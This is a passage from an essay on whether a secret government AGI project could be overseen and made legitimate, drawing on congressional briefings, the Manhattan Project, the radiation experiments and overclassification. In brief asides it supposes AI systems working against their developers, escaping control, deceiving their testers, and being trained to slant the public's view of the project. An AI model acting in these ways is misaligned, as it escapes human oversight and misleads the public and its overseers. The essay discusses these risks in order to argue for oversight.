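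Michigan Public (2026) reported that Trump gave a different reason for keeping quiet, telling reporters that "Congress has a tendency to leak". There is little evidence that small groups of members do. The Obama administration briefed members of the Gang of Eight on the events leading up to the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, according to Scripps News, and that raid stayed secret. In Just Security's *Rep. Jordan’s Dangerous New Panel is Nothing Like the Church Committee*, a retired intelligence officer recalls that, with a few exceptions, members were unlikely to leak what he and his colleagues told them. Eight weeks after the Venezuela raid, on the night before American strikes on Iran, Rubio phoned the Gang of Eight and reached seven of them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rubio alerted Gang of Eight before Iran attack* (2026).

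An administration can also choose whom to brief by party. In June 2025, the Trump administration told Republicans, but not Democrats, about a coming strike on Iranian nuclear sites, PolitiFact reported. That October, defense officials privately explained the legal case for attacking alleged drug boats to selected Republican senators, according to Roll Call's *Warner demands intel sharing after secret GOP Venezuela briefing* (2025). Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee and one of the Gang of Eight, was not invited.

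None of these was officially a covert action, so section 3093 did not guarantee the eight a briefing. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, told reporters in November 2025 that the intelligence agencies gave his committee "a great deal of detail on every operation", but that it had received nothing on the boat strikes until about ten days before he spoke (Michigan Public, 2025). An AGI project run by the military could leave overseers in the same position if Congress relied on custom instead of writing the duty to inform them into law.

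### Who can check the overseers

Even if officials told the overseers everything and the overseers understood it, citizens would still need a reason to trust their verdict. The political theorist Rahul Sagar examined this problem in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007). Democracies share secrets with legislators or judges to try to stop officials from hiding misconduct. But these overseers must keep the secrets too, so the public cannot see the evidence on which they acted. When a committee reports no problems, outsiders cannot tell whether it looked hard and found none, or whether it was lazy, too close to the agency or loyal to the president's party. A second committee set up to watch the first would also need oversight.

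Thompson's second-order publicity does not remove the problem, because citizens can debate a rule that a project must stop if a safety test goes badly, but only people with access to the test results can tell whether officials are following it. Sagar later considered whether leaks could make up for this weakness.

Members of Congress later gave conflicting accounts of the CIA's first briefings on its interrogation program. Nancy Pelosi and Porter Goss, the senior Democrat and Republican on the House Intelligence Committee, attended the same briefing in September 2002. In 2009 Pelosi said that the briefers had told them waterboarding was not in use. Goss was astonished that anyone could claim not to have understood what the CIA was planning to do. Senator Bob Graham, who habitually kept notebooks, checked them against the four dates on which the CIA said it had briefed him and concluded that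 three of the briefings had never happened. Voters had no way to determine who was right, though the answer might have mattered to them in the four congressional elections held between the 2002 briefing and the 2009 dispute.

Sagar's problem is serious, but party rivalry reduces it somewhat. Members of the opposition have a reason to object, so if leaders of both parties have seen the same evidence and vouch for a program, voters have better grounds to trust it than if only the president's allies endorse it. This works only if the opposition gets the same briefing, which is why the Republican-only meetings did more harm than an ordinary breach of courtesy. It also fails when both parties want the same thing, as in 2002, when neither wanted to look soft on terrorism. Fear of losing an AGI race to China could have a similar effect.

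Voters can punish officials for what they can see. *After Good Faith* (Curlee, 2026) recounts that Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, 2026, and that nearly three in four voters told pollsters the Iran war had been a major factor. The result will put opposition members in charge of the intelligence committees in January. The war had closed a major shipping route and was on the news every day, but a safety failure inside a classified laboratory might leave no trace that voters could connect to anyone on the ballot.

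Secret oversight is easier to justify when overseers check whether a project is staying within limits that Congress has set in public. Voters can then judge the limits, even if they have to take the checking partly on trust. If the same few members also set the limits in secret, voters can't judge either the limits or how well they are enforced.

### Oversight designs for an AGI project

Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate confirm the project's leaders. This would help the public before the work became secret, because nominees would have to answer questions in an open hearing about what they would do with a dangerous test result or an illegal order. Confirmation would do little afterwards. The Senate had confirmed all three directors who ran the CIA during the interrogation program, George Tenet, Porter Goss and Michael Hayden.

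*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes a weaker arrangement. After a leak reveals that the leading company's most advanced system may be working against its developers, the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. In one ending, the committee narrowly votes to keep using the system, which eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, it slows down and builds a superintelligence that obeys the committee's members, who then control humanity's future. *AI 2027* does not present this arrangement as a model. The committee knows about the work and has the power to stop it, but voters elected almost none of its members, and "management board" would be a more accurate name because the members also run the project they supervise.

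Congress could instead create a permanent committee for the project, with its own technical staff, as it did for nuclear energy in 1946. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had nine members from each chamber, could write legislation, and had a legal right to be "fully and currently informed" about the work of the Atomic Energy Commission. Few committees have had so much power over a secret program. But members who spend years on one technology tend to be people who like it, and over time the committee became one of the nuclear industry's most reliable supporters. Congress abolished it in 1977.

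An AGI committee would need the expertise even more than the atomic one did. An essay in War on the Rocks lists technical complexity among the reasons congressional overseers of intelligence are struggling to keep up. The retired officer in Just Security remembers members of both parties watching slick videos of drone strikes, often instead of discussing how the CIA chose its targets and whether the strikes helped. Officials running an AGI project could give far more impressive demonstrations, but a committee with its own AI researchers could also ask for the failed tests. To avoid the atomic committee's fate, Congress could rotate the members, give the opposition the chair or the power to demand documents, and bar staff from moving straight into jobs with the project.

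Even a good staff depends on what the project sends it, but independent auditors with clearances could inspect the project themselves. The interrogation study gives reason to doubt auditors who rely on cooperation. CIA personnel gave the agency's own inspector general false information, which went into his 2004 review, and in 2007 Hayden ordered an investigation of the inspector general's office. Auditors for an AGI project should therefore work for Congress and have direct access to the systems, the training records and the complete test results. Their most valuable task might be comparing what officials told the committee with the records. They could publish the result without revealing a technical secret, which would give voters at least some evidence about both the project and its overseers. However, the executive branch controls security clearances, so a president who disliked an audit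 could revoke the auditors' access unless Congress had made that difficult.

The power to stop the project is the hardest to provide. After Bush's veto in 2008, opponents of the interrogation program would have needed two-thirds of both chambers to end it. Congress could instead authorize an AGI project for only a year at a time, or only up to a certain level of capability, so that work would have to stop unless both chambers voted to continue. All 535 members would decide, with advice from the committee and its auditors, and each would have a recorded vote to defend at the next election. They could hear the classified evidence first, since both chambers can meet in closed session. The Senate did so in 1997 before voting on a treaty to ban chemical weapons, and the House did in 2008 during a debate on surveillance. A secret shared with 535 people is more likely to leak, so officials would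 have to keep weights and training methods out of the session, but members would not need them to decide whether the project should continue.

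## Whether public approval afterwards can make a secret decision legitimate

A supporter of a secret AGI project could argue that it would gain legitimacy through retrospective ratification, meaning public approval of a secret decision after officials have carried it out and revealed it. The atomic bomb seems to be a precedent. The US government built atomic bombs in secret and dropped two on Japan, and most Americans approved when they found out.

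### Who in Congress knew about the bomb

*The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States* (Pry, 2010), a study for the Defense Department, names seven members of Congress who knew about the Manhattan Project and describes the common claim that none did as a myth.

At first the Army paid for the Manhattan Project from general funds Congress had already given it. By early 1944 the project needed at least $600 million for the next fiscal year, and its leaders decided that they could not get that much without telling someone. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* describes the two briefings that followed. On February 18, 1944, Secretary of War Henry Stimson met the Speaker of the House, Sam Rayburn, and the majority and minority leaders, John McCormack and Joseph Martin. General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, and Vannevar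 Bush, the engineer who ran the government's wartime research, went with him. Stimson went over the project's history and cost, Bush explained the science and how destructive the weapon was likely to be, and Marshall discussed its place in the plan for winning the war. In June the Senate's two party leaders, Alben Barkley and Wallace White, and the senior members of its military appropriations subcommittee, Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges, heard much the same.

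The leaders then helped hide the money. General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, recalled that Rayburn learned in advance where each request would appear in the budget bill. He and the other two House leaders would tell a few members of the Appropriations Committee not to question those items. Senator Millard Tydings remembered that Marshall asked his committee for a billion dollars and told it not to ask what the money was for, and that the committee asked whether a billion would be enough. Rayburn also dealt with a leak, according to the Statecraft interview *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. When he saw one of the informed members talking to a reporter, he told the reporter that a good American would not write about it.

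Many other members of Congress knew of an enormous secret project. Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson wrote in a *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945), dated February 25, that members were growing impatient because they could learn nothing officially. The project employed 120,000 people, and constituents were passing on rumors of waste. Two weeks earlier, Patterson had told a House subcommittee in closed session that the project was vital to winning the war and had cost $1.2 billion so far. He declined to answer several other questions, and the subcommittee did not object.

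Representative Albert Engel of Michigan did object, telling Patterson that he would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson told Engel that he did not know the nature of the project himself, and reproached him for dictating a letter about it to a stenographer. He then advised Stimson to show Engel what the Army had spent on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel for the time being. Stimson and a colleague of Engel's persuaded him not to raise the matter on the House floor, in return for a visit to some of the project's sites. In May, Engel and four other members spent two days at the plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and came back convinced that the project had spent its money well.

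The seven leaders, four Democrats and three Republicans, had a role much like that of today's Gang of Eight. They knowingly agreed to pay for an atomic weapon, so Congress had a part in building it. But they learned of it about a year after construction of the plants began, and there is no sign that anyone asked them whether the country should use the bomb on a city. The members who voted for the disguised items cannot have authorized a weapon they had never heard of. Bush later defended the arrangement by saying that members trusted their leaders and the leaders trusted Stimson. Pry suggests that Congress may now be too partisan for that kind of trust.

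### What Truman decided

Harry Truman was one of the members of Congress who were not told what the project was for. In 1943, as chair of a Senate committee investigating military spending, he asked about a suspicious plant. Stimson told him by telephone that it was part of a secret project, and Truman replied that this was all he needed to know. Roosevelt's previous vice president, Henry Wallace, had heard about the uranium research in July 1941, according to *The Manhattan Project*, an online history, but Truman, even as vice president, learned nothing of substance until Roosevelt died. Stimson mentioned the subject to him on April 12, 1945, the day he became president, and wrote on April 24, "I think you ought to know about it without much further delay" (*Letter from Henry Stimson to Truman*). Truman got his first full briefing the next day, less than 15 weeks before Hiroshima.

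The historian Alex Wellerstein doubts that Truman ever decided to use the atomic bomb. In his account, which Ross (2026) reviews in *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility*, the project was running without presidential direction by 1945, and Truman let his subordinates carry on. He intervened once before Hiroshima, when Stimson persuaded him to take Kyoto off the list of targets. Wellerstein thinks Truman came away believing that Hiroshima was a military target rather than a city full of civilians, and that the bombing of Nagasaki probably surprised him. The day after Nagasaki, Truman ordered that nobody drop another atomic bomb without his permission. The National Security Archive (2017) also concludes that Truman later claimed more responsibility for the decision than the evidence supports.

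Roosevelt had not settled the question either. According to the Nuclear Secrecy blog, he approved a detailed plan in June 1942 by writing "VB OK FDR" on the cover letter. The plan covered the plants, the organization and the probable size of the explosion, but not whether the bomb was meant for deterrence, a demonstration or a surprise attack. If this is right, Americans who approved of "Truman's decision" in August 1945 were approving of a decision he had hardly made. An AGI project could continue in the same way, with each official assuming that someone else had considered whether it should.

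### How secrecy blocked dissent

In June 1945 a committee of scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, warned that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy trust in the United States and start an arms race. It recommended first demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of other countries. The Franck Report also doubted whether the American public, if it knew what atomic bombs did, would want its country to use them first. Franck brought the report to Washington, but four senior scientists who advised Stimson's committee on the bomb replied that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war.

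Leo Szilard, who had helped to start the project, tried to reach President Truman directly. On July 17, the day after the first atomic test, he and 69 colleagues signed *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), which asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed terms of surrender and refused them. The petition begins with "discoveries of which the people of the United States are not aware." *The Man Who Tried To Halt the Atomic Bombings* includes a letter that Szilard circulated with an earlier draft. In it, he argued that the public's ignorance made the scientists more responsible. He wrote that the scientists were a sample of the population and the only people able to form an opinion.

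That was a generous view of how representative a group of physicists could be. It was also an attempt to address the problem of secret decisions by having insiders stand in for everyone kept unaware. It failed because the petition had to go through the people it criticized. According to the Nuclear Museum, it went from Szilard through the physicist Arthur Compton and an Army colonel to Groves, who did not pass it to Stimson's office until August. An assistant there filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it. A stamp on one copy of *A Petition to the President of the United States* shows that the Atomic Energy Commission declassified it in July 1957.

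A few objections did get through. According to *Secret Revealed After 18 Years*, a 1963 press report, they included a letter from the engineer O. C. Brewster and a dissent by Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the Navy, who wanted to warn Japan.

All of this might not have changed Truman's mind. The Chicago scientists themselves disagreed. When the laboratory polled 150 of them in July, 46% wanted a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender, 15% wanted to use the bomb in whatever way was militarily most effective, and most of the rest preferred a demonstration without an attack. The National Counterintelligence Center also quotes Franck admitting in September 1945 that the officers had been right to insist on secrecy, although at a "stiff price" in wasted talent and time. But a president cannot weigh an argument he never sees, and the same secrecy kept the argument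 from the public when they later judged the decision.

### The verdict of the polls

On August 6, 1945, the White House released a statement that officials had been drafting for weeks. Prologue Magazine recounts that the statement announced the bombing and described the $2 billion program behind it. The statement also called Hiroshima a military base. Six days later the government published the Smyth Report, a history of the project by the physicist Henry Smyth. Smyth said he wrote it because he thought citizens were ultimately responsible for the nation's policy and could not exercise that responsibility without information. He gave them a great deal of information, but almost all of it concerned physics and factories. Readers could not learn from the report how officials had chosen the targets or that scientists had objected.

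A Gallup poll that month found that 85% of Americans approved of using the atomic bomb on Japanese cities and 10% disapproved. A survey for Fortune magazine later in the year found that nearly a quarter wished the United States had quickly dropped many more bombs before Japan had a chance to surrender.

These people were judging at the end of a war, days or months after an event they knew little about. John Hersey's account of six survivors appeared in the New Yorker only in August 1946. His account and other criticism began to trouble the project's former leaders, and one of them, the chemist James Conant, encouraged Stimson to reply. In a 1947 article in Harper's Magazine, Stimson wrote that the decision had been made carefully and had avoided a million American casualties. For years most Americans took this as the standard account. Historians could not check it properly until the government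 began to declassify important records in the 1960s (History News Network's *New Information Spotlights General Dwight D. Eisenhower's Early Misgivings*).

Approval of the atomic bombings of Japan fell over time, though not steadily. Gallup measured it at 53% in 1990 and 57% in 2005. In 2015 the Pew Research Center found that 56% of Americans considered the bombings justified. In 2025 only 35% did, while 31% considered them unjustified and 33% were not sure. Part of that drop came from Pew changing its method and offering "not sure" as an answer. It is hard to say whose approval could have ratified the bombings. Americans in 1945 could still vote against the people responsible but lacked the evidence to judge the decision, and now that most of the evidence is available, nobody is left to hold to account.

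### What was left to decide in 1946

The public did get a real say in who would control atomic energy after the war. A committee appointed by Stimson had drafted a law before the public knew about the bomb, and Truman backed the resulting May-Johnson bill on October 3, 1945. The bill would have given sweeping powers to a new commission, which many scientists feared the Army would dominate. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, opponents also complained that the bill had no means of enforcing its promises to promote science and the general welfare. Its sponsor in the House, Andrew May, allowed a single day of public hearings.

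The scientists who had been unable to get a petition to the president in July could now talk to reporters and lobby Congress, and they did so effectively. The May-Johnson bill stalled, and Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that put civilians in charge. Truman signed a version of it, the Atomic Energy Act, on August 1, 1946. It transferred the whole program from the Army to a five-member civilian commission. The Federation of American Scientists notes that it also continued the Manhattan Project's strict controls on information, so the public's first open decision about atomic energy restricted the information the public would have about later ones.

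One can describe the act as ratification, since Congress openly chose to keep making atomic bombs, but Congress could not choose whether to have invented them or whether to have destroyed two cities. It also left alone the most important power, the president's sole authority to order a nuclear attack, which came from Truman's order after Nagasaki and not from any vote. Civilian control was also less secure than it looked. During the Korean War, Truman handed a small number of bombs to the military without announcing it. Ross connects the transfer to Truman's need for the generals' support when he dismissed Douglas MacArthur, the popular American commander in Korea.

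For an AGI project, the equivalent would be a lively public debate, held after the system was running, about which department should run it and how to share the profits, with no mention of who could give it orders.

### The hydrogen bomb

The decision to develop the hydrogen bomb came four years later and went somewhat better. After the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949, some scientists and officials wanted a crash program to build a weapon perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer. In October all eight advisers present recommended against the program, and six of them wrote that the bomb might become a weapon of genocide. The advisers also wanted the government to declassify enough for a public statement of policy. The commissioners then split three to two against the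 program, while McMahon, who by then chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, pressed Truman to approve it.

On November 1, 1949, while arguing on television for tighter secrecy, Senator Edwin Johnson accidentally gave the public its first news that American scientists were working on a superbomb. Truman chose three officials to advise him. On January 31, 1950, after meeting with them for about seven minutes, he announced that work on the weapon would go ahead.

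This time the president had heard his experts' objections, and he overruled them. Citizens also knew about the weapon nearly three years before its first full test in November 1952. Congress could have refused to pay for it. Twelve prominent physicists responded to the announcement by publicly urging the government to promise never to use the bomb first.

But the citizens who could have objected did not know that the government's own advisers had been unanimous, because their report stayed classified until the 1970s. And in the spring of 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission made Scientific American destroy 3,000 copies of an issue with an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe, although the details it objected to were already public. Ross counts the authorization among Truman's missteps and attributes much of it to anti-communist pressure at home. More openness might therefore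 have led to the same decision, but the public would at least have made it knowing the main arguments.

### Why vindication is not authorization

Suppose a trustee bets a client's savings on a horse and wins. The client may be delighted and have no reason to wish the trustee had acted differently. But she never agreed to the bet, and the trustee has no right to make another.

Mokrosinska takes her idea of vindication, that a community may have no reason to regret a secret act, from the political theorist David Owen. Officials have authority only if the reasons for their action hold in advance, regardless of how it turns out. Vindication comes afterwards, and Owen stresses that it does not justify the act retrospectively. The act was wrong when the officials did it and stays wrong even if everyone is glad they did it. Schoenfeld's defense of the Manhattan Project could at most establish vindication.

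Vindication is also different from popularity. The 85% in Gallup's poll did not regret the bombings, but Owen's test is whether they had reason to, and they lacked much of the information they needed. New facts can change whether an act seems vindicated from one decade to the next, but they can't change whether anyone had authorized it. *The Tragedy of the Einstein Letter and the Gaither Report*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Germany, the rival that the project's founders feared, had given up on building a bomb in June 1942. The essay argues that the main effect of the American effort was to bring nuclear weapons into the world sooner, perhaps by a decade. Albert Einstein, whose letter to Roosevelt helped to start the project, later called his part in it the greatest mistake of his life.

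Some legal scholars nevertheless give later approval a larger role. Mokrosinska cites Oren Gross and Leonard Feldman, who would have the public judge officials who break the law in an emergency and either excuse them or in effect endorse what they did. For example, Abraham Lincoln enlarged the Army without legal authority in the spring of 1861, when the Civil War was beginning and Congress was out of session. In July he told Congress what he had done and said he trusted it to ratify his actions. Congress did so in August.

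Congress's vote protected the people who had carried out Lincoln's orders and gave the larger Army a legal basis from then on. Congress could have refused. Approval after the fact can therefore excuse officials and authorize a policy for the future, but it cannot give people a say in a choice already made. Lincoln's decision was also easier to justify than the Manhattan Project, since he raised the troops openly and Congress could have sent them home.

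### When later approval counts

Public approval afterwards does little to make a secret decision legitimate unless people knew what they were approving, could have refused, and would have changed something by refusing. They therefore need an honest record of the decision, the freedom to condemn it, the power to punish the officials responsible, and the power to reverse it.

| Condition | Atomic bombings, 1945 | Civilian control, 1946 | Hydrogen bomb, 1950 |
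|---|---|---|---|
| Honest record | Partly met: officials published the physics and the cost, but not the dissent or the truth about the target | Mostly met: anyone could read the bills and follow the arguments | Partly met: Truman announced the program but not his advisers' objections |
| Public free to condemn | Met once the news was out | Met | Mostly met, apart from the censored article |
| Officials who can be punished | Weak: Truman faced voters in 1948, but Groves and Stimson never did | Met: the whole House faced an election three months later | Partly met: Truman did not run again, but his party lost in 1952 |
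| Reversible decision | Not met | Met: Congress could amend the act, and did so in 1954 | Met until the first test, and only in part afterwards |

An AGI project could keep a better record than the Manhattan Project did, because computers can log every training run, test result and instruction automatically. Each day, the project could also give Congress or a court a digital fingerprint of its logs, a short code that reveals nothing about their contents but no longer matches if anyone changes them. When the logs were released years later, historians could use the fingerprints to prove that nobody had edited them, but not that they were complete, since officials can always talk without being recorded. Honest officials may also be mistaken, as Truman probably was about Hiroshima, so someone outside the project would need to be able to check what the project told the president.

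The public's freedom to condemn the project is harder to guarantee. In 1947 the Manhattan Project's former leaders defended themselves in a magazine article, and their critics could publish in magazines too. The leaders of a successful AGI project would have a system that might argue better than any person, and they could train it to present the project's history favorably. People who got their news and advice from that system might not notice. The leaders could also buy goodwill. If the government sent every household a share of AGI's profits shortly before revealing the project, it would probably do well in the polls, particularly among people who had lost their jobs to the system and lived on the payments. The leaders could do all this without staging a coup or even lying. Public approval would not vindicate the project if persuasion had merely stopped people from noticing their reasons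 for regret. To guard against this, the public would have to give its verdict before the project's systems were in wide use, or at least while people could still get information from sources the project did not control.

Punishment matters partly because the prospect of it deters officials. Gross argues that officials who know the public may refuse to excuse them will break the rules only when they are confident that the emergency is real. A secret AGI project would weaken this threat. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that former presidents have at least presumptive immunity from prosecution for their official acts, and a president can pardon everyone else involved for federal crimes. A second-term president cannot run again. Impeachment would remain, but two-thirds of the Senate would have to vote to remove someone who commanded the most powerful technology in the world.

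Whether people could reverse the decision depends on when they learn of it. As long as every copy of the weights sits in a few guarded buildings, the government can delete them, and in that respect AGI would be easier to undo than the bombing of Hiroshima. People lose the chance to reverse the decision once a rival has stolen a copy, the system has escaped, or the economy and the armed forces have come to depend on it. They may also lose it if a few people have used the system to make themselves impossible to remove from power. The public would therefore have to learn of the project while it could still be stopped, which means giving its verdict before the most important choices are made.

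The expiring authorization that would let Congress stop a project would also serve this purpose if both chambers voted on renewal in public. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 similarly gives a president 60 days to get approval from Congress for fighting he started without it. Presidents have often evaded that deadline by arguing that their actions did not count as hostilities, so a law on AGI would need a clearer trigger, such as the amount of computing power the project had used.

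## Whether secrecy stays within its security purpose

Congress could tell an AGI project to hide only what would help a rival. The project's own staff would have to apply that rule to each document, including some that would embarrass them. Overclassification means keeping information secret when its release would not harm national security, or classifying it at a higher level than the harm warrants. If overclassification were common inside the project, secrecy that voters had accepted to protect model weights would also hide much of what they needed to judge the people in charge.

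### How information becomes classified

Most American secrets come under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009. An official may classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced, if it fits one of the order's categories, and if the official can identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do. The order forbids classification to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or mistakes, or to prevent embarrassment. It also forbids classification when there is significant doubt about the need for it. But one category is scientific, technological or economic matters relating to national security, and an official could fit almost anything about AGI into it, including a forecast of lost jobs.

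In fiscal year 2024, only 1,661 officials in 19 agencies could decide that something new was secret, according to ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). ISOO, the Information Security Oversight Office, is the part of the National Archives that oversees classification. These officials write guides that list what is secret in their field. Everyone else with a clearance does "derivative" classification, copying the marking whenever they quote or summarize something secret. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (2026) gives the last government-wide counts, from 2017, as 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, or more than 800 for each original one.

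A careless classification guide can produce many unnecessary secrets. ISOO examined nine guides in 2024 and found faults in all but one. Three gave no specific reasons for secrecy or left too much of the decision to the user. At one agency, none of the employees inspectors interviewed knew their guide existed.

### Why officials hide too much

The legal scholar Oona Hathaway, a former special counsel at the Defense Department, argues that officials' incentives almost always favor classifying information, and at a higher level rather than a lower one. An analyst who reveals too much can lose her clearance, her job and even her freedom, but agencies hardly ever punish overclassifying, though the executive order on classification allows them to. Hathaway points out in *Secrecy's End* (2021) that millions of people make these choices in a split second as part of their daily work. Michael Hayden,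 who ran the NSA and later the CIA, once complained about receiving a "Merry Christmas" email marked top secret.

Courts do little to correct this. Prosecutors mainly charge people who reveal secrets under the Espionage Act of 1917, which is older than the classification system and covers information "relating to the national defense", whether or not it is classified. Yet Hathaway found that no court hearing such a prosecution had examined whether a classification marking was justified.

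Officials also use secrecy to protect themselves. In 2017 the Defense Department classified counts of overseas troops that it had routinely published. A lawsuit later forced their release, and the counts showed that President Trump, despite his promises, had not cut troop levels in Iraq until the very end of his term.

Agencies also keep secrets from one another for advantage. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan thought they treated secrets as assets to trade with other agencies. His favorite example was Venona, the Army's project to decode Soviet cables, which helped expose the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs. Moynihan concluded that the Army never told President Truman about it, though some historians think Truman learned of it in other ways. An agency running an AGI project would have similar reasons to hide a failed safety test from a department that wanted to take over the project.

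### How much is overclassified

The bipartisan Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, which Congress created in 1994 and Moynihan chaired, conducted the most thorough official inquiry. Its 1997 report described a deeply rooted culture of secrecy and urged Congress to pass a law allowing classification only where the need was demonstrable. Congress largely ignored the advice. The commission was concerned about security as well as openness. People stop respecting a classification stamp when they see it on everything, and the report's *Chairman's Foreword* states that "unless secrecy is reduced, it cannot be protected".

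The foreword also quotes Senator John Kerry, who had led an inquiry into missing prisoners of war. He thought at most a couple of hundred pages of the thousands of documents his committee had read still deserved to be classified. He said the documents usually stayed secret to hide "negative political information".

The percentages people cite for overclassification are guesses. J. William Leonard, then the head of ISOO, told a House subcommittee in 2004 that over 50% of classified information "really should not be classified", even if it met the criteria. In 2016 Jason Chaffetz, the chairman of a House committee, cited estimates that 50 to 90% of classified material was "not properly labeled". None of these figures came from independent reviewers reading a random sample. They also measure slightly different things, because Leonard was criticizing officials' judgment, Chaffetz was criticizing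 their labels, and Kerry was talking about old files, which had probably become less sensitive over time.

The newest official figures are more careful, but they measure something narrower. ISOO inspectors read 161 classified documents at five agencies in fiscal year 2024 and found errors or discrepancies in 34%. The most frequent was a missing list of sources, and a document without one may still deserve to be secret. ISOO also cannot establish what the system costs. Agencies reported spending $1.5 billion on clearance investigations in 2021, about $300 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024, and ISOO does not know whether spending changed that much or agencies changed how they counted it.

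The belief that overclassification is common is still reasonable, because several of the people who hold it ran the classification system. Nobody knows whether 20% or 80% of classified material is overclassified. That share might not matter much for an AGI project, since officials could classify nearly every page correctly and still misuse secrecy to hide the one page that showed the system was dangerous.

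### The radiation experiments

The radiation experiments that Gutmann and Thompson cite as deep secrets left an unusually clear record of officials' reasons. During the Manhattan Project, doctors injected hospital patients with plutonium to measure how much the body retained. In December 1946 Hymer Friedell, the project's former deputy medical director, recommended declassifying a report on two of these patients, saying it would reveal nothing beyond what the rules already allowed.

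The civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over on January 1, 1947, and on February 28 one of its declassification officers refused to declassify the report. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *The AEC's Reaction* prints his explanation. He said the report's "coldly scientific manner" would have "a very poor effect on the public". He thought the patients had probably consented, but the report did not say so, and without the necessary documents the government could face "a devastating lawsuit".

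On April 17, Colonel O. G. Haywood of the AEC turned this reasoning into a general instruction. He wanted no document released that referred to human experiments and "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". He told staff to classify such documents as secret, according to the text in Deseret News' *Fear of suits, bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994). Until at least 1949, public relations and insurance officials reviewed medical reports before their release. One medical adviser proposed treating research as unclassified only if, among other things, it would not result in "mass hysteria".

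The AEC also wrote ethical rules and then used them as a reason for secrecy. In two letters that year, its general manager, Carroll Wilson, required that experiments offer some hope of helping the patient and that consent be recorded in writing. All 17 plutonium injections before the letters met neither requirement. Since the AEC would declassify only experiments that met its rules, the ones that broke them stayed secret. A 1950 report on the injections became the basis for widespread plutonium safety procedures, but the public could not get it until 1971.

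Meanwhile, AEC officials were saying in public that secrecy should be limited to the needs of national security, as the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *ACHRE Report* found. This is awkward for the view that secrecy is acceptable when the public sets its rules, because citizens in 1947 could have debated and approved the official rule without learning that officials were following a different one. Donohue (2019), in *(Dys)Functional Secrecy*, observes that secrecy of this kind also prevents people whom the government has wronged from going to court, and patients who do not know what a doctor injected have no reason to sue.

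The committee, which President Clinton had appointed, was cautious about judging motives and noted that some officials may have thought that bad publicity would itself endanger national security. It also accepted that some of the secrecy was merited, and found that after about 1950 the government rarely classified the existence of such research. The point about motives makes the case more relevant to AGI, because officials who believe that their project will decide whether the country survives can easily come to sincerely regard criticism of it as a security threat.

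### Born secret

Nuclear weapons information falls under a stricter rule. Ordinary information becomes classified when an official decides it should be. But under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, all data about making or using atomic weapons, or producing the material that fuels them, is restricted from the moment it exists unless the government releases it. People call such data "born secret", and the act makes no exception for a physicist who works something out at home. In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission to review from time to time what it could safely publish, but the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments found that information born secret "often simply remained that way".

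The best-known test of the rule came in 1979, when The Progressive, a political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources, interviews and tours of weapons plants. The government sued to stop publication, arguing that even public facts could be restricted data once someone had assembled them. Hans Bethe, whose own article on the hydrogen bomb the AEC had censored in 1950, gave a statement supporting the government.

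In March, Judge Robert Warren blocked publication. He wrote that a mistaken ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, but that one against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". In September another Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, containing much of the same information. The government dropped its case, and The Progressive ran the article in November. No appeals court ever decided whether the government may treat a private citizen's own ideas as born secret.

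A born-secret rule for AI might cover all unpublished data about how to design and train AGI. Such a rule was at least workable for nuclear data in 1946, because the government controlled almost all the fissionable material and nobody was selling products made from it. But AI companies use largely the same methods for commercial chatbots and programming tools as they would for AGI. An engineer who makes a customer service system more efficient could therefore create a state secret without knowing it. Congress could exempt methods developed with less than a set amount of computing power, but a method discovered on a small system often works on a large one.

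Such a rule would also cover safety discoveries. If a researcher found that a popular training method led systems to deceive their testers, the finding would count as data about training, and companies using the method might never hear of it.

The government may not need a new law to keep some AI research secret. Once laboratories work under defense contracts, officials can classify the results under the existing order. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* that a June 2026 presidential memo called for deeper partnerships with AI companies and told agencies to guard the most advanced models from foreign adversaries. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 might be a better model for AI. Under that law, officials examine a particular patent application, may order the inventor to keep the invention secret, and must normally renew the order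 every year. The inventor can ask for compensation. The law would reach few AI methods as it stands, because companies tend to keep their most valuable ones out of patent applications, but Congress could extend its case-by-case approach.

### The case for caution

Officials can release withheld information later, but they cannot undo a release. In July 2026 Trump said that Bill Pulte, then the acting intelligence chief, could declassify "whatever" he wanted. In *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants* (DiMolfetta, 2026), a former official said that someone who did not care about exposing hacking tools, harming foreign relationships or "getting people killed" could declassify a lot.

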